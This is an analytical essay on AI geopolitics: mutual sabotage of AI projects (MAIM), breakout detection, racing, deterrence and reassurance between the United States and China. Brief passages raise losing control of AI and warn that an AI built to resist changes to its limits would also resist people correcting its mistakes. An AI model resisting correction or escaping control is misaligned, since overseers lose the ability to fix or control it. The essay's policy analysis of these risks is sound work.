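Russia may be more dangerous than China. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the MAIM argument, notes that Vladimir Putin has little chance of reaching superintelligence first. IAPS suggests that Russia may therefore have more reason to sabotage others' AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. That fits the earlier bargaining calculation, in which easy sabotage made war rarer. But if Russia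 trusts its missiles to survive, a war with the United States would harm it far more than falling behind.

### A race between detection and breakout

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four possible futures for AI, one of which, "Threat of Sabotage", is a version of MAIM. In this future, states keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage one another's projects, which doesn't require much cooperation. Barnett and Scher work at MIRI and favour a rival plan, an international halt, but they treat the scenario as a serious possibility.

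On one account, MAIM's stability depends on three things: how well states can see one another's projects, how well they can sabotage them, and the breakout time, which is how long a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Rivals must be able to detect a breakout and stop it before it finishes. If a breakout takes six months, a government that needs two months to notice, one to decide and two to act can stop it with a month to spare. If AI can improve itself to a decisive level in five weeks, the breakout will finish before the same government notices it.

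States can improve their chances by changing any of the three. They could allow monitoring, as the Treaty on Open Skies allowed reconnaissance flights over members' territory. They could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip plants, as the great powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But Barnett and Scher note that if AI systems able to do AI research already exist, breakout may be quick even with few chips. Governments might then have to delete those systems, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

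Sabotage may also become less effective over time, because each attack shows the victim a weakness to fix. The number of methods that still work could fall towards zero, and the attacking government would then have to give up or escalate.

Barnett and Scher rate the MAIM scenario's risk of war as high, the same as for an American national project to dominate AI. They rate its risk of losing control of AI as medium, compared with high for the national project, because development would be slower. They rate both risks as low for their preferred future, an agreed halt. These ratings are judgements, but they suggest that MAIM might allow more time to make AI safe while carrying a high risk of war.

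### What each side would have to show

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will sabotage a leader, and they recommend that states organise themselves around the threat of sabotage. The prediction needs evidence that governments regard a rival's AI project as a threat to their survival and are preparing to disrupt it. Volt Typhoon's access to American power systems is not such evidence, because it predates the race. The recommendation also needs evidence that spies can recognise a recursion with few false alarms, that an attack would gain more than a brief delay, and that the victim would negotiate instead of retaliating.

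Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies will spy on AI projects and look for ways into data centres whether or not anyone endorses MAIM. Critics therefore need to show not only that sabotage is dangerous, but also that agreed red lines and a known escalation ladder would make governments more likely to attack, or that another arrangement would do better. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a verified agreement led by the United States and China to limit AI training, but it would need the same ability to detect cheating as MAIM, and some means of enforcement.

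No government has publicly adopted MAIM as policy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes the lack of a clear American strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as a significant gap. It recommends committing in advance to responses such as sanctions. That would protect the leader's projects from sabotage, whereas MAIM calls for them to remain vulnerable. Wildeford and Delaney had described a tougher version of this deterrence, in which the United States hardens its data centres and promises massive retaliation. They called it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

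### Whether attacks on buildings could still stop a leader

MAIM depends on AI needing a great deal of hardware that an enemy can find and break, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat computing power as the dominant driver of AI performance. Later evidence is less favourable to this view. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

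Training a model with 10²⁶ operations does not take much hardware by current standards. About 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could do it in 90 days. They would draw roughly 45 megawatts, less than half the capacity of the three Yandex sites that Ukraine struck in October. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, about 5,300 of the same chips could train an equally good model a year later.

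If efficiency kept improving at the same estimated rate of sixfold a year, a leader that lost half of its computing power in an attack would need roughly five months to be able to train the same model as quickly as before, and one that lost 90% would need roughly 15 months. Replacement chips would shorten the delay.

But the delay could also be longer, because companies need chips for the experiments that produce better algorithms. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A recursion would need even more of it, since thousands of AI researchers would have to run at once. Destroying data centres would therefore hurt a leader most at the stage Hendrycks and Khoja worry about. Strikes on data centres could slow a leader, but the delay would not help a rival that was years behind and could not use the time.

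Better algorithms also make secret projects easier, because a state can train a given model with fewer chips each year. Barnett and Scher point out that if a dangerous ability needs only a little extra training on an existing model, rivals may get no warning. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as a way to hold off a destabilising race for some years, until states can build something more stable. Falling hardware needs would shorten that period.

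A government still determined to stop a leader would look for attacks that do more damage than destroying a building. IAPS's list of possible Chinese actions includes killing leading AI researchers and detonating nuclear weapons high above the United States to ruin electronics across much of the country. IAPS considers these much less likely than cyberattacks. But the less a leader depends on any one data centre, the less a limited attack would achieve, and the more a desperate rival would have to choose between an ineffective attack and one that starts a war.

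## Whether a single AI leader can avoid provoking attack

Supporters of a unipolar AI strategy want one state to gain an overwhelming lead, and they need its rivals to tolerate the attempt. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the two conflict, because a lead that would let one state dominate the others gives them good reason to attack before it is complete.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

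Katzke and Futerman work out what follows from two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. One, which they do not try to settle, is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage even over nuclear-armed rivals. The other is that governments are rational, care above all about survival and understand what superintelligence could do, since otherwise China would not be racing and the United States would have no need to beat it. If both beliefs are true, China's government would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might decide that a limited attack, by hacking or with conventional missiles, was less dangerous than letting the project finish.

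One argument holds that the United States could race without a serious risk of war in only three ways. China might fail to grasp what superintelligence means, but this contradicts what advocates of racing believe. The United States might hide the project, which is hard because it needs so much electricity, equipment and staff. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

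Espionage creates a similar dilemma. The United States cannot keep a lasting lead if China can steal the work, but security good enough to prevent theft would take away China's easiest way of keeping up and give it more reason to use force. For now, weak American security gives China a reason to stay close behind and copy, as Stalin did. The argument therefore applies most strongly to a plan like Aschenbrenner's, which depends on tight security to stretch a lead of months into one of years.

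Katzke and Futerman assume that the United States would race only out of fear of China. A government might also want superintelligence for its own sake, or as insurance in case China started later. It could then race fairly safely while Chinese leaders remained unconvinced, but a successful project would convince them.

### Whether the lead would be decisive

*Against racing to AGI* questions whether winning the race would let a country dominate its rivals. If AI progress is divided into numbered levels, a country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29, and catching up is usually easier than pushing ahead. The leader would also have to turn its AI into large numbers of weapons, which will be slow while robotics lags behind. And it would have to keep control of its own AI systems, which is hardest when AI improves itself very quickly, the same conditions in which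 its lead would grow fastest.

These doubts make domination less likely, but they reduce the risk of attack only if rivals share them. A government that believed American boasts could attack a project that would never have led to domination. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, therefore advises the leader not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that governments have little control over this, because AI companies attract investment by overselling it.

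Katzke and Futerman think the danger of racing makes cooperation easier than the racers suppose. They describe the race to superintelligence not as a prisoner's dilemma but as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. *Against racing to AGI* starts from a prisoner's dilemma and then lowers the payoffs from racing, to allow for its dangers and for the chance that a lead will not be decisive. Each country's payoffs are as follows:

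| | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | It should hold back if the chance that its rival will is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | above 11% |
| *Against racing to AGI*, the racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | never high enough |
| *Against racing to AGI*, revised | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 100%, and even then it only ties |

The numbers are illustrations, and only their order matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but with the order in the last row, racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if there is any chance that the rival will race. So their case against racing depends on their next proposal, which is to use deterrence, inspections and penalties to change what the rival does.

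Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on trust. In one of their examples, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers either outcome the worst possible, so it races. It would stop only if something lowered its estimate for China below 10%.

### Protecting the lead

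In his chapter for Perry World House and RAND, Mueller divides the ways to avert an attack on an AI programme into protecting it, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival.

Protection makes an attack look unlikely to succeed. A state can shoot down incoming drones, hide or disguise its sites, harden them, and keep spare capacity, including in allied countries. It must spend the money and accept slower progress in advance, and private companies may resist the expense. It must also protect many targets, because an attacker can pick any weak point, such as a chip factory, a power line, a piece of software or a researcher.

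Good defences deter an attack only if attempting it also harms the attacker, as Mueller points out. Otherwise the attacker may as well try, even with poor odds. Suppose a rival values stopping the leader at 10 and loses 0.2, on the same scale, with each sabotage attempt. Sabotage is then worth trying whenever its chance of success is above 2%. Good defences therefore discourage hacking much less than an armoured invasion, which does the attacker far more harm if it fails.

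Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would centre American policy on resilience. They draw on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-equipped forces. They present this as a way to avoid disaster however the race goes, rather than as a plan to win the race or slow it down. A country that could live with coming second would have less reason to race recklessly or to attack a rival that was ahead. The strategy does less to calm a Chinese government that fears American dominance.

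Resilience also conflicts with secrecy. Katzke and Futerman note that extreme security would probably concentrate a project in a few places, where a single strike could do more damage. Dispersing it across many sites gives spies more ways in. A state that wants to keep a long lead therefore needs to concentrate its project, even though dispersal would better protect it against an attack.

Protection also does not remove the rival's motive to attack. In the bargaining example, a laggard that could not use sabotage was more willing to go to war. A leader that shut out hackers but left its data centres open to missiles might therefore push a frightened rival towards using missiles, which are more dangerous.

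### Threatening retaliation

Threatening retaliation can be cheaper than protecting against attack, because the United States and China already have large armed forces and nuclear weapons. Mueller thinks that these forces and weapons do much to discourage an open, large-scale attack, but that neither side would use nuclear weapons over a small or ambiguous one.

Threatening to retaliate in kind would not solve the problem, because a state that is losing the AI race might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to cripple the leader's. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen. The leader would have to threaten something the rival values more, and the rival may then doubt that the leader would follow through. Putting data centres near towns would make the threat more believable, because an attack on them would be more likely to escalate, but Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building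 them away from towns.

Deniable attacks are the hardest to deter. If a rival thinks it has only a one-in-ten chance of being identified, a punishment that would do it 20 units of harm deters it no more than a certain loss of 2 units. Fortunately, attacks small enough to hide usually do less damage. Mueller considers better tools for tracing attacks one of the few measures with no drawback, because they strengthen deterrence without threatening anyone.

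Threats also work worst on the rival that most needs deterring, one that expects ruin even if it doesn't attack. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders thought peace would ruin them too. If Chinese leaders expected an American superintelligence to destroy their state, the threat of a ruinous war would add little to their fears. To deter them, the United States would have to make peace look better.

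### Promising restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the United States might lead in AI without provoking attack. Under restraint, the United States could still build powerful AI and enjoy the benefits, but it would not threaten the existence of its adversaries even if AI made this easy. Patell and Guest argue that restraint deserves comparison with other policies, without claiming that it is the best one.

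Talk is cheap, so a government that wants its rivals to believe it must usually put something at stake. Political scientists distinguish four kinds of costly signal by when a state pays and whether its later conduct changes the bill:

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Weakness if the state may become dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge | It may no longer care about its reputation |
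| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps its word | Handing assets to a third party | The assets may be worth less than domination |

A model in Patell and Guest's appendix fits the case of a president who publicly promises never to use AI to threaten another state's survival. Some invented numbers illustrate how it works. The government is either restrained and would gain nothing from dominating its rival, or aggressive and would gain 50. The rival does not know which. The rival would lose 100 if dominated, and each side would lose 10 in a preventive war now. If the government broke its pledge, it would lose 5 in reputation.

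The rival does better to attack if it thinks the chance that the government is aggressive is above 10%, because at 10% its expected loss from not attacking (10% of 100) equals its loss from the war. Suppose it puts the chance at 30%. A restrained government will make the pledge to avoid war. An aggressive one will make it too, then break it once it is dominant and come out 45 ahead. Since both would make the same pledge, the rival learns nothing from it, and its estimate stays at 30%.

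Spending money on the pledge does not make it more credible. An aggressive government would pay up to 60 to avoid the war, since it would save the 10 that war would cost and go on to win 50. A restrained government would pay only 10. Sunk costs normally show which party is serious because that party will pay more, but here the aggressive government would pay more.

If the penalty for breaking the pledge were 50 or more, even an aggressive government would keep it, and the rival would no longer need to know whether it faced an aggressive one. But few penalties could hurt a dominant state that much. American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to an enemy and won. Other governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing the next deal, and a dominant state may not need one. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem, in which a penalty that looks large today may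 look trivial once the state is far more powerful. They also cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which concluded that the political penalty for breaking promises can make assurances believable, but that finding may not apply to voters whose country has just come to dominate the world.

The other difficulty, which they call the type-shift problem, is that the government's intentions may change. Suppose the rival is 95% sure that the current president is sincere, and the remaining 5% risk is too low for it to attack. If there is also a 10% chance that a successor will be aggressive, the risk rises to 14.5%, and the rival attacks. The prospect of unlimited power might also change the president who made the promise. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled a decisive AI would gain enormous power at home as well, so the institutions that are supposed to hold a president to a promise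 might be the first to weaken.

The United States has made similar promises before, committing to respect other states' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 statement with China. Patell and Guest stress that a record of restraint makes new promises more believable. Their paper is dated 23 February 2026, and five days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran for the second time in a year. Chinese planners would weigh that attack against any new pledge, much as American planners see China's growing arsenal as a reason to discount its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

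### Why a weak promise may still help

The example is deliberately harsh because its rival is sure that the United States will become dominant and that a war could prevent this at little loss. A real rival would be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain one, and whether the United States would use it to destroy other states. Suppose it puts these chances at 50%, 60% and 50%. The combined chance of being destroyed is then 15%, and attacking is the better choice. If reassurance lowers only the last figure, to 30%, the combined chance falls to 9%, and the rival waits. The losses from war with a nuclear power would also be far greater than 10, which raises the threshold for attacking and makes a weaker promise sufficient. The promise also only has to hold until the rival expects to catch up.

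Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining many modest measures. The United States could keep up regular talks, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and tell AI companies to write respect for sovereignty into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Congress could tighten its control over war. At present a president who uses force must notify Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days if Congress does not approve, but an attack planned by AI might be over before either deadline. Past reform bills might not cover a short attack by machines either. One from 2014 required consultation only for combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

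Some of these signals could backfire. The Defense Department runs its most sensitive weapons projects as "special access programs", and it can restrict reports on some of them to a handful of members of Congress. Barring that practice for AI weapons would make American intentions easier to check, but it might also persuade China that such weapons were on the way.

### Making domination impossible

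A leader could go further and remove its own ability to dominate, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that could not design disarming weapons, or AI that would refuse to help anyone with them. Rivals who were sure that the guarantee worked would no longer need to fear the leader's intentions.

Nobody can yet assure rivals that a leader's AI will not help make weapons. Developers cannot reliably make models refuse such work, and anyone who holds a model's parameters can cheaply strip out its safeguards. Rivals would have to check every known advanced system and confirm that there were no secret ones. A model that only did ordinary science might still invent something that its owners could turn into a weapon. A harmless model might also help build a dangerous successor, unless each generation refused to create another without the same limits. Patell and Guest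 warn that an AI built to resist any change to its limits would also resist people who needed to correct its mistakes.

They also sketch three speculative devices:

- **Escrow.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy them.
- **Active shields.** These are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler in 1987.
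- **Automatic degradation.** A mechanism would shut down something valuable, such as the power to military data centres, if the United States struck first.

An advantage of escrow is that the penalty is material and does not depend on voters or reputation. But a state powerful enough to dominate its rival might also be able to take the chips back by force, and the attacks on Amazon's sites in the Gulf showed that data centres abroad are also vulnerable to third parties. Active shields would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the American arsenal. The owner would also try to fool them by faking an attack, and the enemy by hiding one. A simpler limit, such as a missile that disables itself inside certain borders, would be easier to check because it depends only on the missile's location.

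Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent for automatic punishment. Under the deal, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany triggered this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. The deal made the punishment automatic, but other governments still had to carry it out, and a dominant state would be much harder to punish than a weak one like Iran.

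Such measures would require the United States to give up part of its sovereignty. Patell and Guest think it is very unlikely to agree to them today and are not sure that it should.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

Even if promises are hard to believe, the dangerous period might be kept short. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues in the volume from Perry World House and RAND that the main danger is the stretch before AGI arrives, when governments know something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. They then assume the worst, as the superpowers often did between 1945 and 1962. She argues that a faster race would shorten this period, provided governments could roughly judge each side's progress from published test results and the size of its computing sites. She also hopes AGI itself would help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret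 their moves.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that the speed of AI competition is dangerous. Companies already cut corners to keep up, and outside testers who once had months with some new models now often have days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind allow the companies to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Cold War rivals had years to build hotlines and habits of restraint, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks. Brundage fears that a government might feel forced to strike first on incomplete information, or that automated forces might escalate a clash before anyone could stop them.

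Uncertainty causes mistaken attacks, as Debs and Monteiro argued, and the openness Kreps recommends would reduce them. But a sudden loss of power can make it rational for a rival to attack even when nobody is mistaken. If the loss is gradual, the leader can compensate its rival. Openness does not require speed, so a government could follow Kreps's advice to be open without following the advice to move fast.

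Kreps admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and a faster race makes that fear worse. Her estimate that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away also looks too long. Brundage expected computers to do almost all valuable computer-based work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The uncertain period may therefore be short whatever governments do, and they have little time to make it more transparent.

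### Agreements between rivals

A leader can also ask its rival for promises in return. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, and back this up with good intelligence, resilient societies and visible restraint in using new AI weapons. He calls this combination "Resilient Equilibrium". He accepts that there is too little trust for promises to work alone.

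The bargain is uneven if one side is far ahead, because the leader gives up little by promising not to attack, while the other side gives up what may be its last means of stopping the leader. Mazarr partly avoids this problem because he wants the United States to avoid falling decisively behind, not to pull decisively ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. If Chinese leaders agree, a promise not to attack would hold only alongside a promise not to seek dominance, and each side would have to check that the other was keeping its promises.

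Researchers disagree about whether inspections could show that a leader was restraining its AI development. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI and largely separate from the economy, the conditions under which inspections have worked before. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in another chapter for Perry World House and RAND that AI is integrated into the economy, that its civilian and military uses are hard to separate, and that inspectors thorough enough to catch cheating would also learn valuable secrets. So far Vaynman and Volpe look closer to being right, since the strongest American models are commercial products that the armed forces also use. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires visible differences between military and civilian systems, such as separate hardware. That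 would help a leader show that it was keeping a promise about weapons, but not that it had stopped pursuing superintelligence.

Britain has made the most recent diplomatic proposal. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, in which Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20, so the talks would include both the main AI leader and the rivals most likely to resent it.

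Disclosure and independent checks could reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps. A shared rule on human control would also address the fear that an American laboratory might lose control of its AI. It would not reassure a government that fears American domination, because such a government fears a superintelligence that obeys Washington. To reassure that government, the compact would have to limit what states may do to one another with AI, which the British outline does not do.
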